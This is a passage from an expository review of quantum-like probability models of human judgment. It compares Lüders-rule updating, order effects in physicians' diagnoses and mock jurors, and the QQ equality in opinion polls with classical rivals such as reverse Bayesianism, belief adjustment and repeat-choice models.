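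A larger evidence subspace removes the symmetry. With four dimensions, a modeller can choose a belief state and subspaces that match all four of Chad's averages. But any model that matches even three of them, the two ratings of guilt and the 40% for the claim, strangely implies that learning the claim is false would raise the probability of Chad's guilt from 1.5% to at least about 10%. The projection of the belief state onto Chad's guilt is the sum of two parts, one running through "the claim is true" and one through "the claim is false". The part through "true" has length √(0.40 × 0.34) = 0.37, but the whole projection has length √0.015 = 0.12. The part through "false" must therefore have a length of at least 0.25 to cancel most of the other. Squaring 0.25 and dividing by 0.60, the probability that the claim is false, gives the 10%.

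So a student who learned that the story about the car was a lie would have to suspect Chad more than before, at 10% or above instead of 1.5%. Bayes's rule requires the opposite, since a truth that makes him look guilty must have a denial that makes him look innocent. Neither experiment included this condition. (The calculation treats the averages as the ratings of one typical student, as the paper's own model does.)

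Basieva and colleagues call their projector an existence proof and acknowledge that the quantum rule allows most changes from one set of probabilities to another. The model shows that a probability can jump from zero under the Lüders rule, but it does not predict whether Chad's probability should rise to 5%, 34% or 90%.

### A confession with probability zero

The Lüders rule also fails when the evidence had a probability of zero, because the projected belief state has zero length and cannot be rescaled. In *Believing the Unbelievable*, the philosopher of science John Earman (2020) argues that Bayes's rule and the Lüders rule are both undefined for such evidence, and that people do learn things to which they gave no credence.

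Most students in the claim group had rated Chad's guilt at zero before the researchers told them that he had confessed. Basieva and colleagues also present a simplified five-axis model in which Chad's prior is exactly zero, so projecting the belief state onto his guilt gives the zero vector. They list the probability of the claim given his guilt as 0, though strictly the rule leaves it undefined. The students put it at 79%. The quantum rule can therefore move a student's rating of Chad's guilt above zero after news of a motive, but not after news of a confession.

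Earman does identify a solution for cases where the evidence is a single direction. Only one state makes such evidence certain, so a person who accepts it can adopt that state even if its probability was zero. A student could then move straight to Chad's axis after the confession. In the five-axis model this gives the claim a probability of 23/32, or 72%, close to the students' 79%, although that model was built to raise Chad to 65% and not to 34%. The student's earlier beliefs again do not affect the result.

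### Tiny priors, smoothing and grouped suspects

The simplest classical reply is that a rating of 0 means "almost 0". Basieva and colleagues accept that some zeros may be shorthand for a number like 0.00001, since they allowed long decimals without encouraging them. The requirement that ten ratings add up to 100 probably produced extra zeros too. But a tiny prior makes the jump harder to explain, because a smaller prior lowers the highest posterior a Bayesian can reach. If the claim has a probability of 40%, a Bayesian needs a prior of at least 0.34 × 0.40, or 13.6%, to reach 34%, so a classical explanation also has to account for the claim's 40% probability.

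Tiny priors don't solve the general problem for long either. Earman notes that a person who learns something with certainty must then assign probability zero to everything that contradicts it, so one update is enough to bring zeros back. Some philosophers instead treat conditional probabilities as basic and define them even when the condition has probability zero. However, many such definitions are consistent with the same prior, and the theory doesn't determine which one to use.

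Statisticians often use smoothing, which adds a small amount to every option so that none has zero probability. Basieva and colleagues object that people usually apply it only after a new possibility has turned up. That objection is weaker here because the students had a full list of suspects from the start. But smoothing would still have given Chad only a small prior, so the same ceiling would apply.

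The researchers also examine the theory of belief functions, which Glenn Shafer published in 1976. In this theory, a person can assign belief to a group of options without dividing it among the members. A student might give 50% to the burglar, 40% to the cleaner and gardener together, and 10% to everyone else as a group. Learning that Chad had a motive could then move the whole 10% to him, although his individual rating had been zero. This simple version doesn't fit the results. Chad rose to 34%, well above the 10% in this example, and the other suspects' shares fell when they should have stayed the same. The cleaner's dropped from 28% to 16%. Basieva and colleagues concede that a more elaborate grouping might fit, but they don't explore one.

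### Other rules that escape from zero

The other suspects lose probability in a simple pattern that economists call reverse Bayesianism. When an event that once had no probability becomes possible, the probabilities of the older options shrink in proportion, so their ratios stay the same. Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, ran two experiments with prizes and coloured marbles in urns and found no systematic departure from this pattern. The published version, *Revising Beliefs in Light of Unforeseen Events* (2025), adds that people do abandon their old view when the whole situation may have changed.

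Under reverse Bayesianism, once Chad has 34%, every other suspect should keep about two thirds of the earlier rating. That would put the cleaner at 19%, the gardener at 15%, the burglar at 16% and Matt at 7%. The students' averages were 16%, 14%, 17% and 8%. Bayes's rule also predicts proportional losses if the motive concerns only Chad. The quantum-like model has to take each of these ratings from the data, whereas reverse Bayesianism calculates them from the first ratings and Chad's new share, but does not predict that share.

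*Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (Ortoleva, 2012) offers another account, in which an agent follows Bayes's rule for ordinary news. After news that seemed very improbable, the agent reconsiders which prior to hold and picks the one that looks best in light of that news. On this account, a student who hears about an 11-year-old's car crash might drop the assumption that the family is innocent and start again from a different prior.

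Jumps like Chad's also occur in a much larger experiment without a detective story. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 Americans photographs of faces and asked how probable it was that each person was over 21. Participants then saw an AI system's recommendation, either "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and could revise their answers. When their first answer was at most 10% and the recommendation was "over", the average answer rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. The system gave the "over" recommendation for about 83% of the people who were over 21 and 30% of those who weren't. With those rates, Bayes's rule would raise 2.5% to only about 7%, provided the system's errors were unrelated to what the participant saw in the photograph.

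Kovach and colleagues compared three rules, none of them quantum. A flexible version of Bayes's rule did worst, largely because it predicts the smallest changes in belief when priors are extreme, and the researchers had to count each reported 0 as 0.5% to fit it at all. The other two rules average the prior with a belief that agrees with the recommendation. With the weights the researchers estimated for one of these, the contraction rule, a prior of exactly zero rises to about 26% after an "over" recommendation. Averaging can therefore raise a prior of zero without the vectors used in quantum models.

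The extreme ratings in this experiment may also overstate how sure people were. Participants often chose values near 0 or 100, yet their first answers fell on the correct side of 50% only 62% of the time. The students who gave Chad a zero may have chosen that number just as carelessly.

### What the students learned from being told

The most promising Bayesian reply is that the motive group learned more than the fact that Chad owed money. They also learned that the story's author had chosen to mention it, with a remark that Jane's jewellery would cover the cost, and mystery writers include such details for a reason. A Bayesian reader who starts at 1.5% will reach 34% if the passage seems about 34 times as probable in a story where Chad is the thief as in one where he isn't.

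Readers may also doubt what they are told about the source of their information. In the Bayesian model of *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026), an agent assigns probabilities to the source being as described or being some other source, and updates them when the message arrives.

This reply also addresses the problem of the 40% rating. The claim group rated the claim only after reading it, so 40% is the probability that the claim is true given that somebody has made it. Before reading it, few students would have thought it likely that a boy in primary school had crashed a car and owed a mechanic money. If they would have put the probability below about 4.4% (1.5 divided by 34), the whole jump is consistent with Bayes's rule.

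The ratio test then compares mismatched quantities, because its ratings of the claim come from students who had already read it, while the prior rating of guilt comes from students who had not. A matched test would need guilt ratings from students who had read the claim but did not yet know whether it was true. To fit Bayes's rule, given the other averages, these ratings would have to average about 17% for Chad and 19% for John. The claim group could have rated the suspects again before the confession. If they had still rated Chad near 1.5%, this reply would fail.

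## Experiment: medical and legal evidence heard in different orders

The students who read about the theft all learned the facts in the same order. A simpler test of Bayes's rule gives two groups the same evidence in opposite orders and compares their final probabilities. The rule requires these to be equal. *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision* (Jacobs, 2025) proves this in general form.

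### Doctors and a suspected infection

For *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998) sent a questionnaire to 400 randomly chosen family physicians and received 315 usable replies. It described a young woman with pain on urinating, and the physicians estimated the probability that she had a urinary tract infection. One group then read her medical history and the findings of a physical examination, which pointed to an infection, followed by laboratory results, which pointed away from one. The other group read the laboratory results first. Everyone gave a new estimate after each piece of information. Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues (2011) print the averages at each stage in *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*:

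| Order | Complaint only | After first item | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination first | 67% | 78% | 51% |
| Laboratory results first | 68% | 44% | 59% |

The groups started level and finished 8 points apart (p = 0.03). Each ended closer to the view supported by the evidence it had read last, which psychologists call a recency effect.

The odds of an infection are its probability divided by the probability of no infection. Bayes's rule multiplies these odds by one factor for each piece of evidence, and the product of the two factors must be the same in either order. Judging by the averages, the difference arose because both pieces of evidence changed the odds more when they came second. The history and examination multiplied the odds by about 1.7 when they came first and 1.8 when they came second, while the laboratory results multiplied them by 0.37 when they came first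 and 0.29 when they came second.

Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, found recency whether physicians gave an estimate after each item or a single one at the end, so repeated requests for an estimate do not seem to cause the effect. It appeared among both more and less experienced physicians. Fading memory also seems an unlikely cause, because Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park reported in 1986 that, in judgments made step by step, how much people recall is unrelated to how strongly order affects them.

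### Mock jurors

The physicians' questionnaire produced only six averages, too few to separate competing models. Jennifer Trueblood and Jerome Busemeyer therefore ran a larger study, published in 2011, with 291 undergraduates at Indiana University. Each student read eight invented cases of robbery, larceny or burglary and rated the probability of guilt in each case three times, first before any evidence, then after one side's evidence, and finally after the other side's.

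The researchers varied the strength of each side's case as well as the order. In one burglary, for example, a strong prosecution was three sentences long and a weak defence was one. They paired weak and strong prosecutions with weak and strong defences, and presented each of the four pairs in both orders. About 38 students rated each case in each order.

Before any evidence the average rating of guilt was 46%. A weak prosecution on its own raised it to 65% and a strong one to 81%, while a weak defence lowered it to 39% and a strong one to 28%. The ratings after both sides had spoken were:

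| Evidence | Prosecution first | Defence first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prosecution, weak defence | 52% | 62% | 10 points |
| Weak prosecution, strong defence | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Strong prosecution, weak defence | 69% | 78% | 9 points |
| Strong prosecution, strong defence | 54% | 69% | 15 points |

Students rated guilt as more probable when the prosecution spoke last in all four comparisons, and each difference was significant at p < 0.001. The effect is moderate but large enough to matter in a courtroom. When both sides had strong cases, the average student was nearly undecided after hearing the prosecution first, but fairly confident of guilt after hearing it last.

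### Three points of view on one case

A classical model of the juror needs eight combinations, because the defendant is guilty or innocent, and the prosecution's and defence's evidence can each be positive (for guilt) or negative (against it). A quantum-like model with one axis for each combination would make all the questions compatible, so order would have no effect. Trueblood and Busemeyer's quantum inference model instead uses four axes, one for each pairing of guilty or innocent with positive or negative evidence. The juror has three sets of these axes, one for a naive point of view before the evidence, one for the prosecution's and one for the defence's. All three sets lie in the same four-dimensional space, rotated relative to one another.

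The calculation for a strong prosecution followed by a strong defence runs as follows.

1. The belief state starts with coordinates on the naive axes. Squaring the two "guilty" coordinates must give a total of 0.459, the average first rating, and the model splits this equally because the juror knows nothing about the evidence yet. Each "guilty" coordinate is therefore √(0.459/2) = 0.479, and each "innocent" one is √(0.541/2) = 0.520.
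2. When the prosecution speaks, the juror looks at the case from its point of view. The belief state stays where it is, but the model works out its coordinates on the prosecution's axes.
3. The juror accepts the prosecution's positive evidence. The model projects the belief state onto the plane of the two "positive" axes, which sets the other two coordinates to 0, and rescales it to length one.
4. The squared coordinate on "guilty, positive" is now the probability of guilt. In the fitted model it is 0.87, which leaves 0.13 for "innocent, positive".
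5. The defence then speaks, and the model works out the coordinates of the new state on the defence's axes. Its weight, which lay on only two of the prosecution's axes, can now spread over all four of the defence's.
6. Projecting onto the defence's "negative" plane and rescaling gives a probability of guilt of 0.53.

In the opposite order the same model gives 0.275 after the defence and 0.70 after the prosecution. The final results differ because the projectors for each side's evidence do not commute. Each projection partly undoes the previous one, so the side heard last has the greatest influence.

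In this model, rating the probability of guilt does not change a juror's belief state. According to Busemeyer and colleagues, a juror who gives a rating is still undecided, and only a definite verdict would project the state onto "guilty" or "innocent".

The rotations contain the model's free parameters. Changing from the naive coordinates to those of one side means multiplying them by the matrix

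U = exp(−ixH)

where H is a fixed table of four rows and four columns and x is a number that sets how far to turn. With x at 0, the side's point of view is the same as the naive one. H is the sum of two parts, one of which shifts the belief state between positive and negative evidence. The other shifts it towards guilt where the evidence is positive and towards innocence where it is negative. The matrix contains the imaginary number i, so the coordinates become complex, and the Born rule squares their sizes.

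The model has four values of x to estimate, for the weak prosecution, the strong prosecution, the weak defence and the strong defence. The starting point of 0.459 also comes from the data. This leaves twelve average ratings to explain, eight of which follow both sides' cases and have no parameters of their own. Trueblood and Busemeyer took H from earlier models of the prisoner's dilemma and of a task in which people classify faces, which limits how much they could adapt it to the jurors. However, the form of H and the number of dimensions are also choices that affect the predictions, and they are not included in the count of four parameters.

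The fitted model predicts recency in all four pairs and puts the twelve ratings in the right order. The sum of its squared errors is 0.0058, so a typical prediction is off by about 2 percentage points. The largest error is for the strong prosecution on its own, where the model predicts 87% and the students gave 81%. This error accounts for almost three quarters of the total squared error.

### Belief adjustment

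Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn had proposed the main rival in 1992. In their belief-adjustment model, people start from their current belief as an anchor and move it up or down with each new piece of evidence:

new belief = old belief + w × (s − R)

Here s is the strength of the evidence, R is a reference point, and w is a weight that depends on the old belief. For evidence that raises belief, w is one minus the old belief, so a belief already close to certainty can rise only a little. For evidence that lowers belief, w is the old belief. The model has two main forms. In the averaging form, s lies between 0 and 1, R is the old belief, and the new belief is a weighted average of the old one and the evidence. In the adding form, s lies between −1 and 1 and R is 0.

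Busemeyer and colleagues fitted the averaging form to the same twelve ratings with the same number of parameters, one strength for each kind of evidence. Its sum of squared errors was 0.0704, twelve times that of the quantum model. The averaging form does produce recency, but too much for the two strong cases. It predicts a difference of 32 points, compared with 15 in the students' ratings.

No choice of evidence strengths lets the model match all the students' judgements. Even the strongest possible evidence of guilt (s = 1) raises the probability from 0.459 only to 0.459 + 0.541 × 0.541 = 0.75, but the students reached 0.81 after the strong prosecution. The fitted model also predicts that the weak defence would raise the probability of guilt from 46% to 50%, whereas the students lowered it to 39%.

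The adding form is a much stronger rival. Suppose a prosecution has strength p and a defence has strength −d. If the defence speaks first, the final belief works out higher by exactly p × d than if the prosecution speaks first. The adding form therefore also predicts recency for any two opposing cases. Trueblood and Busemeyer found that the quantum model fitted their data better than this form too, but on the twelve averages above there is almost nothing between them. With strengths of 0.32 and 0.62 for the two prosecutions and −0.14 and −0.36 for the two defences, the adding form has a sum of squared errors of about 0.0059, against 0.0058. (This calculation uses the published averages and is not in the paper.)

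The size of the recency effect, in percentage points, shows where each model goes wrong:

| Evidence | Students | Quantum | Averaging | Adding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak prosecution, weak defence | 10 | 14 | 4 | 4 |
| Weak prosecution, strong defence | 10 | 8 | 13 | 12 |
| Strong prosecution, weak defence | 9 | 7 | 16 | 9 |
| Strong prosecution, strong defence | 15 | 18 | 32 | 22 |

In the adding form, the effect is a product of two strengths, so it grows quickly as the evidence gets stronger. Among the students, it grew only slightly. The quantum model comes closer to this result, but its error on the strong prosecution cancels that advantage.

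To distinguish the quantum model from the adding form, Trueblood and Busemeyer needed a prediction on which the two disagree whatever their parameters. In the adding form, a piece of evidence has the same strength regardless of the other evidence, whereas in the quantum model its effect depends on how it relates to what the juror has already accepted. A second experiment tested for this dependence, and the results strongly favoured the quantum model. The quantum model also fit mock-juror data published by Craig McKenzie, Susanna Lee and Karen Chen in 2002 better than a more elaborate belief-adjustment model, which had more parameters than the quantum model. The evidence against the averaging form comes from the size and direction of the students' ratings, while the evidence against the adding form comes mainly from the second experiment.

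The physicians' ratings raise a different problem for Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model. According to Chapman and colleagues, the model predicts recency when people revise their judgment step by step, but it predicts that early evidence will dominate when they give a single judgment at the end. The physicians showed recency with both procedures. However, Hogarth and Einhorn expected recency with either procedure when a task is complex, and a clinical case may be complex enough.

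### Classical explanations of order

On average, the mock jurors combined the evidence roughly as Bayes's rule requires, but the order of the two cases pushed their ratings above or below the Bayesian answer. Their ratings after hearing one side imply that a strong prosecution multiplied the odds of guilt by about 4.9 and a strong defence multiplied them by 0.45. A Bayesian who treats the two cases as independent would apply both factors to the starting odds of 0.85 and reach odds of 1.87, or a probability of 65%. The jurors gave 54% in one order and 69% in the other. For the remaining pairs of cases, the same calculation gives 58%, 46% and 76%, and each figure lies between the jurors' ratings for the two orders.

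A Bayesian model can produce the order effect if it treats the order as another piece of evidence, which requires the probability of each order given guilt and given innocence. To match the students' judgments, hearing the defence first and the prosecution last would have to multiply the odds of guilt by between 1.5 and 1.9, compared with the opposite order. Busemeyer and colleagues object that such a model only redescribes the result until somebody explains where these probabilities come from. The order was also random in the experiments, so it carried no information about guilt.

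The second objection is weaker than it looks, because outside a laboratory people are used to order meaning something. Jacobs gives the example of two sentences, "Alice is sick" and "Bob visits Alice". In that order Bob seems kind, but in the reverse order he may seem to have made her ill. Jacobs offers this as a case where order affects people's judgments but not the result of Bayes's rule. Yet a Bayesian listener could assume that people tell events in the order they happened, so that the two versions describe different events. Jurors might likewise attach a meaning to who speaks last. An experimenter could test this by tossing a coin in front of them to choose the order. The jurors would then have no good reason to read anything into the order, so such a reason could not justify any recency effect that remained.

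Order can also matter in classical probability when the evidence is uncertain. Bayes's rule assumes that a person becomes sure of the evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for the case where an experience only changes the probability of E to some new value q:

new P(H) = P(H | E) × q + P(H | not E) × (1 − q)

Suppose a juror would give guilt a probability of 0.9 if the getaway car was blue and 0.2 if it wasn't. One witness leaves the juror 80% sure that the car was blue, so the probability of guilt is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. A second witness, who saw the car in poor light, lowers the juror's confidence that it was blue to 30%, and the probability of guilt falls to 0.41. If the witnesses testify in the opposite order, and each leaves the juror with the same confidence as before, the probability of guilt ends at 0.76. Jeffrey's rule gives a large recency effect here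 using a single joint distribution, without the state vectors of a quantum model.

The order of the witnesses matters if each supplies a new probability for "blue", because the second probability replaces the first. It does not matter if each witness multiplies the odds of "blue" by a factor. For a juror who starts at 50%, the first witness's factor is 4 and the second's is 3/7, so the probability of "blue" ends at 63% and that of guilt at 0.64 in either order. Many philosophers think the order effect harmless for this reason. Someone who says "I'm now 30% sure" after hearing both witnesses has already taken the first into account, so the figure would not have been 30% had the second witness come first. The rule therefore does not require jurors to show recency, but because it can produce order effects, an order effect alone is not evidence of quantum probability.

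### Between quantum and classical

Busemeyer and colleagues argue that people use incompatible representations when they lack experience of how the facts combine. Training seems to reduce some order effects, which suggests that the same person might reason in a quantum-like way about unfamiliar problems and classically about familiar ones. Trueblood, Yearsley and Pothos (2017) developed this idea in *A Quantum Probability Framework for Human Probabilistic Inference*, which arranges models in a hierarchy from fully quantum to fully classical.

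Their problems involve two causes and one effect, such as whether diet and exercise lead to weight loss. A classical reasoner needs a probability for each of the eight combinations of three yes-no facts, and with six facts the number rises to 64. Treating some of the facts as incompatible reduces the number of dimensions, and with it the amount to remember. The hierarchy has these levels:

- In the two-dimensional model, all three facts are incompatible and each answer has a single axis.
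- A noisy version of the two-dimensional model lets a little of each answer leak into its opposite.
- Two models have four dimensions. In one, the causes are compatible with each other but not with the effect. In the other, each cause is compatible with the effect but not with the other cause.
- In the eight-dimensional model, everything is compatible, which makes it an ordinary classical model. A narrower version adds Patricia Cheng's theory of causal power, in which each cause has a fixed strength for producing the effect.

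The earlier experiments contradict the simplest model. In that model each answer has one axis, so accepting the latest fact moves everyone to the same state, and earlier evidence no longer counts. Physicians who read the history and examination last should therefore have ended at 78%, the estimate of those who had read nothing else, but they ended at 59%. The mock jurors gave 81% after a strong prosecution alone and 69% when a strong defence came before it.

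In the first experiment on the hierarchy, 58 undergraduates learned about an invented animal, either a shrimp or an ant. The shrimp could have a high or low level of a neurotransmitter, a fast or normal sleep cycle, and a high or low body weight. The students read that a high level and a fast cycle each caused high weight, while a low level and a normal cycle each caused low weight. They had to pass quizzes on this before continuing. They then judged newly caught animals by choosing the high value, the low value or "equally likely", which the researchers scored as 1, 0 and 0.5. Facts about an animal stayed on the screen once shown, so forgetting could not explain any effect of order.

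When the two causes favored the same answer, order made no detectable difference, though the scores were already close to 0 or 1. When the causes conflicted, scores shifted strongly toward the cause presented last. For a shrimp with a high neurotransmitter level and a normal sleep cycle, the average score for high weight was 0.42 when the sleep cycle came last and 0.68 when the neurotransmitter level came last. For a shrimp with a low neurotransmitter level and a fast sleep cycle, it was 0.63 when the sleep cycle came last and 0.37 when the neurotransmitter level came last.

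Trueblood and colleagues fitted each model to 19 average scores and compared the fits with the deviance information criterion, which combines a measure of how poorly a model fits the data with a penalty for flexibility. Lower values are better, and a gap of 10 or more usually counts as strong evidence.

| Model | Parameters | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 6 | −25.2 |
| Two dimensions, noisy | 7 | −39.0 |
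| Four dimensions, causes incompatible | 10 | −4.0 |
| Four dimensions, causes compatible | 10 | −42.6 |
| Eight dimensions, general classical | 8 | −25.3 |
| Eight dimensions, causal power | 5 | −25.9 |

All six models also share two parameters that turn probabilities into choices. Two of the quantum-like models performed much better than both classical ones. Overfitting was a serious risk because the models had up to 12 parameters for 19 numbers, so the researchers also fitted them to half of the students and predicted the other half. The same two models performed best.

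The best-fitting model is a problem for the quantum explanation of recency, as Trueblood and colleagues acknowledge. It treats the causes as compatible with each other, so it predicts no effect of the order in which students learn about them, yet that effect was the experiment's clearest departure from Bayes's rule. The noisy two-dimensional model predicts an order effect, and the gap of 3.6 between the two models is too small to choose between them. The four-dimensional model with incompatible causes, which also allows for recency, had the worst fit of all. The experiment therefore favours some incompatibility over none, but doesn't settle which questions are incompatible.

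These comparisons rest mainly on group averages, so they cannot show how many students reasoned at each level. A class with some nearly classical students and some strongly quantum-like ones could produce averages that match neither. For their second experiment, with another 58 students, Trueblood and colleagues asked for ratings from 0 to 100 and fitted the models to each person separately. The third experiment repeated the questions and added the Cognitive Reflection Test, a few short puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. As the task became familiar, the classical model fit the ratings better. The best model also differed between students, and these differences were related to their test scores. The researchers had predicted that people who deliberate would be closer to the classical end than people who answer by intuition.

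This link with familiarity makes the hierarchy more than a set of models from which researchers pick the best fit after seeing the data. But the link fits poorly with the medical results. Family physicians see urinary infections regularly, so on this account long practice should have given them a classical representation and removed the order effect. Bergus and colleagues still found the effect in this diagnosis, and Chapman and colleagues found it in both experienced and less experienced physicians.

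## Opinion polls: two questions asked in both orders

The quantum-like models of jurors and students used several parameters fitted to the data they had to explain, and in the jurors' case a rival model with as many free parameters fit nearly as well. Opinion polls allow a stricter test. Pollsters sometimes split a sample in half and ask each half the same two yes-no questions in opposite orders. The Lüders rule implies a relation between the two sets of answers that has no free parameters.

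### The Clinton–Gore poll

On 6 and 7 September 1997, Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought that President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and asked the same question about Vice President Al Gore. Half of the respondents heard the Clinton question first, and the rest heard the Gore question first. Clinton's rating was 50% when Gallup asked about him first and 57% when it asked about him second, while Gore's was 68% first and 60% second. Gore's lead was therefore 18 points in answers to the first question and 3 points in answers to the second.

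Wang and Busemeyer give the joint answers of the 879 people who said yes or no to both questions:

| Clinton honest? | Gore honest? | Clinton asked first | Gore asked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.4899 | 0.5625 |
| Yes | No | 0.0447 | 0.0255 |
| No | Yes | 0.1767 | 0.1991 |
| No | No | 0.2886 | 0.2130 |

With Gore first, the share who called both men honest was 7 points higher, and the share who called neither honest was almost 8 points lower. These changes nearly cancel, so the share who gave the same answer to both questions was 0.7785 with Clinton first and 0.7755 with Gore first. Wang and Busemeyer's "QQ equality" (QQ stands for "quantum question") is the prediction that these two shares are equal.

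### Deriving the equality

Write A and B for the projectors for "yes" to the two questions. The projectors for "no" are A′ = 1 − A and B′ = 1 − B, where 1 is the operation that leaves every vector unchanged. If A comes first, the probability of two yeses is ‖BAψ‖². Projecting twice onto the same subspace has the same effect as projecting once, so AA = A and BB = B, and ‖BAψ‖² is the inner product of ψ with ABAψ. In the same way, the probability of two noes is the inner product of ψ with A′B′A′ψ. Multiplying out gives

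A′B′A′ = (1 − A)(1 − B)(1 − A) = 1 − A − B + AB + BA − ABA

Adding ABA, for the two yeses, removes the last term:

ABA + A′B′A′ = 1 − A − B + AB + BA

Swapping A and B leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the probability of giving the same answer twice is the same in both orders. In terms of probabilities it is

P(same answer) = 1 − P(A) − P(B) + 2x

P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities of "yes" to questions A and B when each is asked first, and x is the inner product of Aψ and Bψ (its real part, if the coordinates are complex).

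The equality holds for any belief state, any angles between the subspaces and any number of dimensions. A researcher can therefore test it by counting answers, and no choice of parameters could make the model fit if the counts violated the equality. It also holds for a poll of respondents with different beliefs, because it holds for each person and the poll's joint shares are averages of the individual probabilities.

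The number x also determines both order effects. In the model, when A moves from first place to second, the share saying yes to A rises by twice the difference between P(yes to B, then yes to A) and x. For the Clinton–Gore poll, x is about 0.537, which gives a rise of 5 points for Clinton and a fall of 9 for Gore, as in the poll. But x comes from the data, so the model can fit either a narrowing or a widening gap and doesn't predict which will happen.

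Under the QQ equality, question order may change any of the four rows of the table, provided that the changes cancel within the "same answer" pair and within the "different answers" pair. A Bayesian with one joint distribution for both questions expects no row to change, and so satisfies the equality trivially. The equality can therefore provide evidence for the quantum rule only when order changes the answers.

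In the Clinton–Gore poll, the two "same answer" shares differ by only 0.3 points, but the standard error of that difference is 2.8 points. A poll of this size could easily have missed a true violation of 4 points.

### More polls and two experiments

Wang and Busemeyer took three further Gallup polls from a 2002 review by David Moore, who had chosen them to illustrate different kinds of order effect. They also ran two experiments, each with about 220 participants. The table shows how many percentage points the share of "yes" answers changed when a question was asked second instead of first, and how far the data departed from the QQ equality. The standard errors are calculated from the published test statistics.

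| Questions | Change, first topic | Change, second topic | Violation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty of Clinton / Gore | +5 | −9 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Honesty of Newt Gingrich / Bob Dole | −7 | +3 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| White people's hostility to black people / the reverse | +12 | +10 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Hall of Fame for Pete Rose / Joe Jackson | −12 | −13 | 15.1 | 2.9 |
| Racial hostility, laboratory | +23 | +15 | 7.6 | 6.2 |
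| Affirmative action for minorities / women, laboratory | +7 | −5 | 4.3 | 5.2 |

Only the Rose–Jackson poll departs significantly from the equality. The two experiments were too small to test the equality well, since even a 10-point violation would not have been significant in either.

In *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) analysed 70 American surveys, each with a nationally representative sample of 651 to 3,006 people, and the two laboratory experiments. To measure the order effect in each data set, they added up the sizes of the changes in the two "same answer" rows, did the same for the two "different answers" rows, and took the larger total. For Clinton and Gore that total is 15 points. They found statistically significant order effects in most of the 72 data sets, and the QQ equality held reliably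 across them.

That is a striking record for a prediction with no adjustable parameters. Social scientists can seldom derive an exact equality from a theory before looking at the data. However, more than half of the surveys used one of just two pairs of questions. Of the 66 surveys that the Pew Research Center ran between 2001 and 2011, 26 asked whether people approved of the president's performance and whether they were satisfied with the way things were going in the country. Another 15 asked about the Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress.

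### The baseball exception

A July 1999 Gallup poll, which is not among the 72, asked whether two banned baseball players, Pete Rose and "Shoeless" Joe Jackson, should be eligible for the sport's Hall of Fame. About 66% of respondents gave the same answer for both men when asked about Rose first, compared with 81% when asked about Jackson first.

Many respondents knew little about the players, so the interviewer gave background before each question. Respondents heard that Rose was ineligible because of charges that he had gambled on baseball, and Jackson because of charges that he had taken gamblers' money to fix the 1919 World Series. Wang and Busemeyer argue that this puts the poll outside their model. The derivation uses the same ψ in both orders and assumes that only the first answer changes ψ before the second question. In this poll, the two groups heard different facts before their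 first question, and both heard more facts before their second.

The explanation is reasonable, but it came after Gallup's results were public, and almost any question conveys some information. Researchers could use "new information" to explain away other failures unless they decide in advance which polls the exception covers. A cleaner test would give everyone both pieces of background before either question, because the model would then predict that the equality holds.

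*Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) fits the Clinton–Gore and Rose–Jackson data exactly with a formalism more general than the standard quantum one. In that analysis, the two data sets have a similar structure although only one satisfies the QQ equality, so the equality may not be a test of quantum structure. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) points out that a violation counts only against quantum-like models that update by projection, since more general instruments can break the equality.

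### Respondents who repeat their first answer

Wang and Busemeyer considered classical alternatives. A Bayesian model can treat the question order as evidence, and a Markov model, in which a person moves at random between mental states, can make the second answer depend on the first. Both can produce order effects, but neither generally satisfies the QQ equality, so Wang and colleagues challenged other researchers to find a classical model that does.

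David Kellen, Henrik Singmann and William Batchelder responded in 2018 with a class of "repeat-choice" models in *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*. A simple model of this kind shows how repetition can produce the pattern. The numbers and calculations in the rest of this subsection are illustrative and do not come from their paper. Suppose that 48% of people think both Clinton and Gore are honest, 5% trust only Clinton, 28% trust only Gore and 19% trust neither. These opinions don't depend on the order of the questions. But one person in three answers the second question by repeating their first answer, regardless of their opinion.

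With Clinton first, a third of the 28% who trust only Gore say no twice, and a third of the 5% who trust only Clinton say yes twice. With Gore first, a third of the 28% say yes twice instead. The results come close to the poll:

| Clinton / Gore | Clinton first: poll | Clinton first: model | Gore first: poll | Gore first: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes / yes | 49.0% | 49.7% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
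| Yes / no | 4.5% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| No / yes | 17.7% | 18.7% | 19.9% | 18.7% |
| No / no | 28.9% | 28.3% | 21.3% | 20.7% |

The QQ equality holds exactly in this model. In either order, two thirds of the remaining 33% don't repeat themselves, so 22% of people give two different answers. The model also makes a stronger prediction than the quantum rule, that neither of the "different answers" rows should depend on order. The small changes in those rows of the actual poll are within sampling error.

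This simple model can only pull the two ratings towards each other, by equal amounts. It can't explain the poll on racial hostility, where both shares rose when the question came second. Both would rise if people repeated a "yes" more often than a "no". The equality would then be off by the difference between the two repetition rates times the difference between the shares who say yes to each question when it comes first. In this poll those shares were 42% and 46%, about 4.5 points apart. Even if people repeated a "yes" with probability 0.8 and a "no" with probability 0.2, the equality would be off by only 2.7 points, about one standard error.

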